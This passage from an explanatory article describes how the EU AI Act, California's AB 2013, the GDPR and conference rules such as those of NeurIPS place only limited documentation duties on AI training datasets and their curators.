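Very few of these requirements apply to datasets. The closest is the AI Act's summary of training content. Under the Commission's template, developers must name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by volume of content. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Both laws put the duty on whoever trains or offers the model. A company that trained an image generator on CommonPool would have to name the dataset, but the curators who published it would not have to file anything.

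European data protection law can apply earlier. The GDPR requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. A European team that planned to scrape billions of images of people would probably need one, but would normally write it for its own files, and the law doesn't require publication.

Most academic models also fall outside these laws. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and no university is likely to reach California's threshold for computing power. None of the instruments in the table covers benchmarks, code, prompts or logs. NIST's draft templates cover datasets, but they are voluntary. The strictest rule for most academic datasets therefore probably comes from a conference such as NeurIPS, which can reject a paper if the dataset's metadata is incomplete. That rule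 doesn't apply to a team that uploads a dataset to Hugging Face without submitting a paper.
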